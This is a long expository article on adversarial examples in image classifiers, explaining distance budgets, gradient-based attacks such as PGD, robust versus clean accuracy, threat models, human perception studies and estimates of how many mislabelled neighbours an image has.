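# The near-identical neighbours of an image and the task of classifying all of them correctly

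## Images as points, classifiers and adversarial examples

Image classification is the task of giving a digital picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". The best programs for this are neural networks, which people train on large collections of labelled pictures instead of writing the rules by hand. An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has altered slightly to make such a program mislabel it, although a person sees little or no difference from the original. Face recognition and self-driving cars rely on trained classifiers, so this fault matters outside the laboratory, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to remove it. The difficulty is easier to understand if we treat a picture as a point in a space and the alterations as short moves away from it.

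### A picture as a list of numbers

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes including airplane and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky's files store each number in one byte, so it takes one of 256 levels, from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). The other common test collection, ImageNet, has photographs in 1,000 classes, and classifiers usually process them at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

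Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and 3,072 fix a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The geometry below uses only distance and direction, which work in such a space much as they do in a room. D stands for the number of dimensions. Researchers often divide every value by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1 and one brightness level is a step of 1/255.

### Scores, confidence and the gradient

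A classifier for CIFAR-10 takes in 3,072 colour values and outputs ten scores, one for each class. In the simplest kind, each score is a weighted sum of the colour values plus a constant. A neural network stacks many such sums with simple nonlinear steps between them. In both kinds, the weights are fixed once training ends, so the same image always produces the same scores.

Raw scores can be any size, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. In *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cat picture that scores 3.2 for "cat" and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing them by their sum gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability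 is the classifier's confidence, so here the classifier chooses the wrong label with 87% confidence.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is. This is usually the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For the cat it is −log 0.13 = 2.04. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. During training, a program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The program then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many times.

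An attacker uses the same method but holds the weights fixed and optimises the picture, as the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture has one entry for every colour value. A positive entry means that brightening the value slightly makes the classifier more wrong, a negative entry means that darkening it does, and the size of the entry shows how strongly the value affects the loss. A single backward pass through the network yields all 3,072 entries, so the attacker doesn't have to try each change separately. The entries are reliable only for very small changes, so after a larger move the attacker has to compute the gradient again.

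### Two distances and the usual budgets

Defining "slightly altered" requires a number for the size of the change. For example, if a picture has only three grey pixels, at levels 100, 150 and 200, and these become 103, 146 and 200, the changes are +3, −4 and 0.

- The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single value, whatever its sign. Here it is 4.
- The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance. Here it is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.

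The same definitions apply to a colour photograph, with the maximum or the sum taken over all D colour values. If the values run from 0 to 1, both distances shrink by a factor of 255, to about 0.016 and 0.020.

A neighbour of a picture is any picture that differs from it by no more than a stated amount, called the budget and written ε. A picture's neighbourhood is the set of all its neighbours. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of defended classifiers with fixed budgets. These are an L∞ distance of 8/255 or an L2 distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L∞ distance of 4/255 for ImageNet. Researchers had chosen these budgets in earlier work so that the true label should stay the same throughout the neighbourhood. They were still standard in 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers.

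An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in the picture move by up to eight levels, up or down, at the same time. An L2 budget of 0.5 instead limits the overall size of the change, so an attacker could move one colour value by 127 levels or all 3,072 values by a little over two levels each. Neither neighbourhood contains the other. Moving every value by the full eight levels produces a picture at an L2 distance of about 1.74, far outside the L2 budget, while moving one value by 127 levels far exceeds the L∞ budget. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little without both the distance and the budget.

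### The discovery, and the standard search

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Most people in the field assumed that a network that labels new photographs well should also keep its labels under tiny changes, since such changes do not alter what a photograph shows. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues took a picture and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change, in L2 distance, that would make the network give that label while keeping all colour values within their range. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they approximated it by using a standard optimiser to lower a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label.

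The search succeeded on every sample tried, for networks trained on handwritten digits, for the ImageNet network AlexNet, and for a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. With AlexNet, it altered a range of correctly labelled photographs so that the network classified them all as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness levels. Many of the altered pictures also misled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on entirely different pictures. The result was therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, and an attacker could sometimes succeed without access to the network under attack.

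A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a method that needs much less computation. It computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every colour value by the full budget in the direction of its sign. This is the best possible move if the loss is linear, because an L∞ budget limits each value separately. A step the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, gave to a photograph. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, with a larger budget, the method raised one network's error rate to 87%, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

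A real network's loss does not rise in a straight line, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an L∞ budget each step is

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)), x − ε, x + ε )

Here x is the original picture, xₜ the altered picture after t steps, y the correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the picture, and α the step size. "Clip" pulls any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest end of it. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs; climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

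The three grey pixels can again be used to work through one step by hand. The original is x = (100, 150, 200), the budget is ε = 8 levels and the step is α = 2, so the first pixel may range from 92 to 108, the second from 142 to 158 and the third from 192 to 208. Suppose the search has reached (107, 143, 203), where the gradient is (0.4, −1.3, 0.02).

1. The signs of the gradient are (+1, −1, +1).
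2. A step of two levels along them leads to (109, 141, 205).
3. The first value is above 108 and the second below 142, so clipping returns them to those limits. The new picture is (108, 142, 205).

The third pixel changed by the full step, although its gradient entry was tiny, because the method ignores the sizes of the entries. The attacker then computes the gradient at the new picture and repeats the step until the label changes or the loss stops rising. In practice, the attacker also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255, and often starts from several random points in the neighbourhood because the search can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

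Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The peaks it reached were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that more restarts of the same method would gain little. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out an isolated, much higher peak that no gradient-based search would find.

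### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

A classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage of test images whose whole neighbourhood it labels correctly, so a single mislabelled neighbour makes an image count as a failure. Robust accuracy depends on the distance measure and budget that define the neighbourhood. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because each image belongs to its own neighbourhood.

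Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can differ greatly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. For every test image that the network labelled correctly, the attacks found a neighbour that it mislabelled. Defended classifiers have higher robust accuracy. Most of them use adversarial training, which means training on the worst neighbour that a search finds for each training image. Bunzel computed the averages below for defended models published up to 2024.

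| Images | Distance and budget | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The most robust of the 98 models in the first row reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so attacks find a mislabelled neighbour for roughly one in five of the images it classifies correctly. Its robustness also comes with a loss of about six points of clean accuracy compared with the best ordinary classifier, which labels 99.5% of clean images correctly.

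All of these robust accuracies are upper bounds. Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds a mislabelled neighbour for 3,000 of those. The 3,000 failures are certain, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered images and check the labels. For the other 6,000, there may be no mislabelled neighbour, or the search may have been too weak to find one. The robust accuracy is therefore at most 60%. Further attacks cannot raise this figure, and one that finds mislabelled neighbours for 500 more images would lower it to 55%.

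Computing the exact figure would remove the doubt, but Croce and colleagues point out that this is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Their ranking instead uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier ones failed. Running several attacks tightens the bound but does not make it exact.

An attacker needs to find only one mislabelled neighbour of an image, while a defender has to ensure that there are none, even among neighbours that no search has checked. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, argues that every defence has to deal with this, and that each image has, by a rough estimate, some 10¹⁰⁰ neighbours that look almost the same to a person but that a trained classifier labels very differently. That is too many to correct one at a time, so a defence has to fix the labels of enormous numbers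 of neighbours together.

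## Deciding which neighbours a defence must label correctly

Anyone who builds or judges a defence first needs a rule for which altered pictures it must label correctly. This rule and the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do make up the threat model. Ideally the rule would include every picture that looks the same as the original to a person, and no others. Nobody can state that rule exactly, so researchers use substitutes that a computer can check. They also have to decide whether the defence must label every picture in the set correctly, nearly every one, or only those that a particular attack finds.

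### Five kinds of neighbourhood

The L∞ and L2 limits are popular largely because a program can quickly check whether an altered image is within them and easily adjust one that isn't. The L∞ limit also prevents conspicuous spots, which an L2 limit allows. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compared five simple kinds of attack and found that L2 attacks were the strongest for a given degree of visibility.

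A third option, L0, caps the number of pixels that change and lets those pixels take any value. It suits an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign but can't alter the rest of the scene. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that the altered stop signs in one well-known experiment were conspicuous, and that the changes were small only by the L0 measure.

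Small shifts and rotations form a fourth set. They matter even without an attacker, because a slight camera movement produces them. A defence against small changes to every pixel does not protect against them, as Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) note in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*.

The fifth approach measures distance with a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues used an existing measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which feeds both pictures through an image classifier and records the outputs of its layers. It rescales the outputs at each position in a layer to a vector of length one, then divides each layer's outputs by the square root of the layer's area (width times height) so that large layers do not dominate. The LPIPS distance is the L2 distance between the two resulting lists of numbers.

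To test whether this matches what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants an original and an altered picture for one second each, with a quarter of a second of blank screen between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The share of "different" answers for each type and strength of attack correlated closely with the average LPIPS distance (r = 0.94) when LPIPS used AlexNet. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched people's answers better than L2 did. The correlation is between averages, though, so it is weaker evidence about any single pair of pictures.

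The choice of set matters because protection against one kind of change carries over poorly to another. Laidlaw and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on the worst neighbours from different sets, then attacked each one in four ways. "Warping" here means moving small parts of the picture by slightly different amounts.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Warping | Recolouring | All four attacks |
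|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

The last column gives the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under all four attacks. The L∞-trained classifier would do respectably in a ranking based only on L∞ attacks, but its share here is one in a hundred. Training against LPIPS neighbours gives a far higher share, even though it uses none of the four attacks. Compared with L∞ training, it lowers clean accuracy by 15 points and L∞ robustness by 20, and an attack that searches the LPIPS neighbourhood directly still reduces the classifier's accuracy to 9.8%.

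The method is also somewhat circular. It is meant to test whether deep networks can be trusted, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that our best measures of visual similarity are themselves deep networks.

### Look-alikes far away and different objects nearby

The L∞ and L2 distances can greatly overstate how much a picture has changed. Suppose the left half of a 32 × 32 colour picture is a flat dark grey at level 50 and the right half is a flat light grey at level 200. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, it looks the same to a person, but the 32 × 3 = 96 colour values in one column each change by 150 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the L∞ distance is 150/255, or 0.59, nearly 19 times the usual budget of 8/255. The L2 distance is 0.59 × √96, or about 5.8, more than 11 times the usual budget of 0.5.

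Raising the budget to include such shifts doesn't work, because the larger neighbourhood also contains pictures of something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied these cases in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), using MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They took a test digit, found its closest match among the training digits of other classes after small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to look more like that match within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the results. With an L∞ budget of 0.4 (102 brightness levels), at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the hand-made ones.

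The classifiers mostly kept the old label, as they had been trained to do. One of them came with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change within 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the 100 automatic examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it matched only 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed only that the classifier's answer would stay the same within that distance, and the correct answer sometimes changed. Undefended networks did better on the digits whose label had changed, because they had not learned to ignore changes of that size.

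Tramèr and colleagues explain why no budget includes exactly the pictures that should keep the original label when the distance measure does not match human judgement. Let ε* be the distance from a picture to the nearest one with a different true label. Some pictures beyond ε* still show the original object, and the classifier may mislabel them if the budget is below ε* and leaves them out. A budget above ε* includes a picture whose true label has changed, so a defence that gives the whole neighbourhood the original label must get that picture wrong.

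A better distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose that, under some distance, pictures with the same true label were always closer together than pictures with different labels. We could then keep one example of each class and classify every new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

It is less clear how much this matters at the standard budgets. The MNIST budget is about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, about three times the largest L2 distance that an L∞ budget of 4/255 permits. They also cite work in which changes of 16/255 made a cat resemble a shower-curtain print and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. Changed labels are therefore a serious problem for proposals to train at 32/255 and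 a smaller one at 8/255. A human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, covered under training, provides evidence on the 8/255 case.

With photographs, researchers need people to judge whether altering an image has changed its correct label. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this by generating pictures of curves, where the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of parameters, so it can alter the parameters slightly and recompute the correct answer.

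After training on 66 million such pictures, a network labelled 98.75% of new ones correctly. Over half of its mistakes were very close to the point where the true answer changes, compared with 6% of all pictures, and many of these were hard for people too. Kindermans and Staats consider such errors excusable. When they attacked the network by altering the curve's parameters, accuracy fell only to 94.8%, and the errors again tended to be near that point. When they attacked it with very hard-to-see changes to the pixels instead, accuracy fell to 12.86%, and the network failed on both easy and hard curves.

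A defender can perhaps treat an error on a borderline picture as less serious than an error on an obvious one. This distinction is hard to apply to photographs, because no program can measure how close one is to the true boundary between classes.

### Whether small changes sway people too

All of this assumes that people still give a picture the same label after it changes by a few brightness levels. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. An attack had pushed one version towards, for example, "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, a truck. With changes of at most two levels out of 255, they chose the version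 pushed towards the class they were asked about on 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the changes chose that version on 85.3% of trials.

The effect was tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. People gave different answers about the same pair when asked different questions, so they cannot simply have been choosing the more distorted picture. But when Veerabadran and colleagues showed people a single altered picture and asked them to classify it, people made few mistakes, even at 16 levels. The changes influenced which picture people chose when forced to compare two near-identical ones, but did not alter what the pictures appeared to show.

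People are more vulnerable when they have less time. In another of their experiments, participants briefly saw pictures with changes of up to 32 levels. They chose the wrong class about 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the same changes were upside down. Some of that difference may come from changes that cover up useful detail, since a smaller gap remained when there was no time limit.

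Earlier studies of more visible alterations disagree about how well people can predict a machine's label for an altered image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they often can, even for pictures resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with the machine was weak, and close to chance once the experiments controlled for which pictures and possible answers were used. Neither result does much to excuse a defence that mislabels a neighbour. At budgets of a few levels people still see the original object, so the original label remains the right standard.

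### Every neighbour, nearly every neighbour, or none that a search finds

Once the set of neighbours is fixed, the strictest requirement is that the classifier label all of them correctly. Robust accuracy is based on this requirement, which is appropriate when the attacker has a copy of the classifier. Such an attacker can search privately for as long as necessary and then submit a single picture, so limiting the number of attempts gives no protection. Making mislabelled neighbours rare does not help either if a search can still find them.

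In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose a weaker requirement. They choose a probability distribution over the neighbours and a tolerance ρ, and an image passes if a neighbour drawn from that distribution is mislabelled with probability at most ρ. With a uniform distribution and ρ = 0.01, the classifier may mislabel up to 1% of the neighbourhood. They compared both requirements on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

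| Training method | Clean accuracy | Pictures with at least 99% of neighbours correct | Accuracy under a gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Their method performs best on the weaker demand and barely reduces clean accuracy. It gives no protection against a deliberate search, because the 1% of a neighbourhood that may be mislabelled still contains an enormous number of images, and the attack finds them directly.

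Robey and colleagues also compare the two demands in a simple model with two classes of normally distributed data. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the best linear classifier's loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero roughly as 1/√D as the number of dimensions, D, grows, but with zero tolerance the loss does not shrink. This does not establish that real photographs behave the same way, though the results in the table are consistent with it.

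Requiring a defence to label all but a small share of neighbours correctly is suitable for random disturbances such as sensor noise, which are not aimed at the classifier's mistakes. The distribution used to draw the neighbours must resemble the real noise, and the tolerated share must be small enough for the number of pictures the system will process. A tolerance of 1% gives little security even against an attacker who guesses blindly, because 100 random tries will find at least one mislabelled neighbour with a probability of about 63%. If the share is one in a billion, 1,000 tries succeed about once in a million cases. An attacker who learns from each answer will do better.

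If an attacker can make only a limited number of queries, a more natural requirement is that a specified search finds no error within a specified number of attempts. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a social media site that bans a user after the first forbidden upload, where it may be reasonable to assume that the attacker gets few tries. The test is informative only if its search is at least as good as the attacker's and allows the same kinds of change. For example, Gilmer and colleagues drew random straight lines across MNIST digits to test a defence that nobody had yet broken within its L∞ budget. They found an error in a median of six queries, without access to the network's weights.

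Requiring a defence to label every neighbour correctly is right when an attacker can search freely and needs only one success. The requirement is too strong for random noise, and it is wrong for neighbours that show a different object from the original image. It can also be too strong when a system may decline to answer. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest on pictures of birds and bicycles in which a classifier could abstain on any attacked picture but lost if it made one confident mistake. The classifier also had to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly, so that it could not abstain on everything.

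The effect on clean accuracy also matters, because most defences lower it. Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, argues there that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### Attackers who do not stay near an image

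Gilmer and colleagues object to using this framework for security. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, but found no convincing example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate the changes. Spammers create their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no expertise and works in any lighting.

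An attacker may not need to alter a picture at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. The typical defence makes this attack easier, because it mislabels more unaltered pictures than an ordinary classifier does.

The main argument for small neighbourhoods is that they make measurement possible. If every neighbour keeps the original photograph's label, a program can check a defence's answers on millions of altered pictures without asking people to label them. Gilmer and colleagues accept this argument and describe the method as a way to carry labels from known pictures to new ones. Without a distance limit, somebody has to look at each picture. In the contest that Brown and colleagues designed, an attack counted only if all the human judges agreed on what the picture showed.

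Small neighbourhoods also serve as a minimum test. An attacker who can submit any digital picture can submit a neighbour, so a classifier that mislabels neighbours is vulnerable to that attacker. The argument is weaker for an attacker who must hold an object up to a camera and cannot set individual pixels. Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Goodfellow and colleagues intended this test as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones, but by 2018 Gilmer and colleagues judged that it had not.

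Newer evidence supports that judgement. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand L∞ changes of 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of the classifiers would favour different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The classifiers each agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

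The average of about 50% follows from the design, because whenever two classifiers disagree, a person's choice matches exactly one of them. It is more informative that none of the four did clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures lie outside the neighbourhoods that the defences are designed to cover, so these results don't contradict what is claimed for the defences. However, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link among the 17 between accuracy under attack and agreement with people.

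## Counting the neighbours and the mislabelled ones

A defender who has to get every neighbour right will want to know how many neighbours there are and how many of them the classifier gets wrong. Three numbers are easy to confuse: the number of neighbours a picture has, the number of those that the classifier mislabels, and the number of separate class regions near the picture. A class region is a connected part of image space in which the classifier gives every image the same label.

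Suppose a picture has a single grey pixel, at level 100, and the budget is eight levels. The picture then has 17 neighbours, at levels 92 to 108, including itself. If the classifier mislabels levels 92 to 94 and levels 107 and 108, it mislabels five neighbours, which lie in two class regions with a correct region between them. In a real photograph, the numbers of neighbours, mislabelled neighbours and mislabelled regions can differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, and knowing about one may not help us much in estimating the others.

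### How many neighbours a picture has

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, each colour value can take at most 17 levels, counting the original, eight above it and eight below. Multiplying these choices across all 3,072 values gives up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, neighbours. A value that starts at 0 or 255 can move in only one direction and so has nine levels, but even a picture made up entirely of such values has 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, neighbours. ImageNet's budget is smaller, at 4/255, but its pictures have 150,528 values with up to nine levels each, which gives up to about 10¹⁴³⁶⁴⁰ neighbours. For the L2 budget of 0.5, which allows no such simple product, the volume of a 3,072-dimensional ball of that radius gives a rough estimate of 10³⁰⁰⁰ neighbours for a CIFAR-10 picture.

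A machine that checked a billion billion pictures every second for ten billion years would get through about 3 × 10³⁵.

Brown and colleagues made a similar count for ImageNet pictures of 229 × 229 pixels and a budget of 16 levels. They allowed 32 values for each of the 52,441 pixels and got 32⁵²⁴⁴¹, or about 10⁷⁸⁹³². They meant this as an upper bound, but it is too low, because a change of up to 16 levels either way allows 33 values and every pixel has three colours. With both corrections the count is about 10²³⁸⁸⁹⁷. They wanted to show that the neighbourhoods of all the test pictures together cover a vanishing fraction of possible images. They print that fraction as 10⁻⁴⁴⁹⁴, but their formula gives about 10⁻⁴⁷³⁵⁴, which also supports their conclusion.

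There are too many neighbours to check one at a time, but their number alone doesn't make a defence hard. The number depends partly on the file format. If each colour value had 16 bits instead of eight, the same CIFAR-10 neighbourhood would hold about 10¹¹¹⁰³ pictures, and the classifier's task would hardly change. When the loss is linear, a single step along the signs of the gradient finds the neighbour with the highest loss, however many there are. The difficulty depends more on how the classifier's labels are arranged among the neighbours.

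### One change that redirects many pictures

Fort's figure of 10¹⁰⁰ is an attempt to describe that arrangement, based on an experiment with what Fort calls multi-attacks. A multi-attack is a search for a single change, P, that sends many pictures to many classes at once. For example, adding the same P might change the label of a cat picture to "tree", a tortoise picture to "plane" and a house picture to "dinosaur".

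At each step of the search, the program adds P to all n pictures, computes the loss of each for its chosen class, and averages the n losses. It then computes the gradient of the average with respect to P and updates P with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each value in P. Fort recorded the size of P but set no limit on it.

Fort mainly attacked a ResNet-50, a widely used network, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. He enlarged pictures from CIFAR-10 to 224 × 224 pixels and drew the target classes at random. After 200 steps, the attack succeeded on every picture in batches of up to about 160. In larger batches it redirected more pictures in total but missed some. Fort suspects that the optimisation then favours the easier pictures, so the totals from large batches probably overstate how many arbitrary pictures one change can control.

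Resolution made a large difference. When Fort applied the change at a lower resolution and then enlarged the result, fewer pictures reached their targets, and P had a larger L∞ size but about the same L2 size. Judging by eye, the number of successes grew in proportion to the logarithm of the resolution.

To test ensembles, Fort trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, averaged the scores of some or all of them, and attacked 128 pictures at once. The attack could redirect fewer pictures when the average included more networks. A change of a given size redirected more pictures for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels than for one trained on the real labels. Replacing the photographs with random noise of the same mean and spread made no visible difference, which suggests the effect has little to do with what the pictures show.

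### From 160 pictures to 10¹⁰⁰ regions

Fort turns the size of the largest successful batch into a number of regions with a simple model. Imagine that N regions of high confidence surround each picture, and that moving by the same P from two different pictures leads to unrelated regions. If there are C classes, a random P then takes one picture to its chosen class with probability 1/C, and takes all n pictures to theirs with probability 1/Cⁿ. For at least one such P to exist among N possibilities, N/Cⁿ must be at least 1, so

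N ≈ Cⁿ

This is 10⁴⁸⁰ for C = 1,000 and n = 160, and 10¹⁰⁰ for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and n = 100. Fort states the result as 10 to a power of the order of 100, and the model doesn't justify more precision than that.

One problem with the estimate is that much of what it counts lies outside the neighbourhoods that defenders usually try to cover. Fort acknowledges that the L∞ changes are large compared with 8/255, even at full resolution.

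The more serious problem is the assumption that regions behave like independent random draws. A classifier with very few regions can pass the same test. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier is linear near each picture. Picture i keeps its label as long as mᵢ + gᵢ · P is positive, where mᵢ is the margin by which the correct class leads before the change, gᵢ is the gradient of that lead, and gᵢ · P is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of gᵢ and P. The boundary is then a flat surface with one region on each side. For two pictures with three pixels each, let the margins be 2 and 3 and the gradients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

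| Change P | Lead for picture 1 | Lead for picture 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 3 | Both keep their labels |
| (−3, 0, 0) | −1 | 3 | Only picture 1 changes |
| (0, 0, −4) | 2 | −1 | Only picture 2 changes |
| (−3, 0, −4) | −1 | −1 | Both change |

All four patterns of labels occur, although each picture has only two regions around it. The same holds for n pictures whenever the gradients are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The n equations gᵢ · P = tᵢ then have a solution for any choice of the numbers tᵢ. We can set tᵢ to −2mᵢ for every picture whose label should change and to 0 for the rest, so each of the 2ⁿ patterns has a P that produces it. For 160 pictures, Fort's formula with C = 2 would give about 10⁴⁸ regions around each picture, although there are only two.

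The formula goes wrong because it counts combinations. If each of n pictures has R regions around it, a shared change can produce up to Rⁿ patterns of labels. Finding all Cⁿ patterns therefore requires only that R be at least C, and for the ImageNet network 1,000 regions per picture would do. There is enough room for this in image space. Fixing how far the target class leads each of the other 999 takes 999 equations per picture, so independent gradients for 150 pictures fit into the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture. (That this is close to Fort's 160 is probably a coincidence, since an attack only has to put the target class in front and needn't fix every lead.)

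Under a linear model, multi-attacks also need large changes. If the gradients are perpendicular and the pictures are equally hard to flip, changing all n labels takes √n times the L2 distance needed to change one, or about 12.6 times for 160 pictures.

There is some evidence that real networks are nearly linear in this sense. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. This supports the linear model for small changes, but it is weaker evidence about the larger distances that Fort's attack covers.

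### Lines and planes through a single picture

Fort's other experiments start from one picture, so they are more directly relevant to its neighbours. In one, the program searched for a change P whose multiples would each give the picture a chosen label. It found a change that gave a picture of an airplane five chosen labels in turn, at one to five times the change's strength, and another that did the same for a container ship with ten labels. A third change got a picture of a duck labelled "nematode" (a kind of worm) at every multiple from 1 to 60, and the label held up to a multiple of about 160, far beyond the range the program had optimised.

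Fort also searched for pairs of changes, which together with the starting picture define a plane in image space. In one such plane, the labels for a grid of 288 pictures formed the letters "AGI" in the class "laptop" and the outline of a tortoise in the class "turtle", on a background of "daisy".

The line through ten classes is direct evidence of at least ten regions, though a linear classifier could produce it too. Every region of a linear classifier is convex, so a straight line can pass through many of them but enters each only once. The plane shows separate letters in one class, which cannot be slices of a convex region, so the network is not linear over the distances involved. But the letters, the tortoise and the background make up only a handful of regions, and there may be fewer than the plane shows. Parts that look separate in a flat slice can join up outside it, as the fingers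 of a hand do.

In a more telling test, described in an appendix to the paper, Fort replaced the different pictures with 64 copies of one picture, each with its own random noise, and tried to send them to 64 classes. With a little noise this failed, because the copies all responded in the same way. It worked as well as with 64 different pictures only when the standard deviation of the noise reached about 0.3, by which point the classifier gave almost no probability to the original class. If tiny, unrelated cells filled the space around a picture, a small random shift should have separated the copies. The test ran for only 20 steps, so it isn't conclusive, but it counts against the random-draw model.

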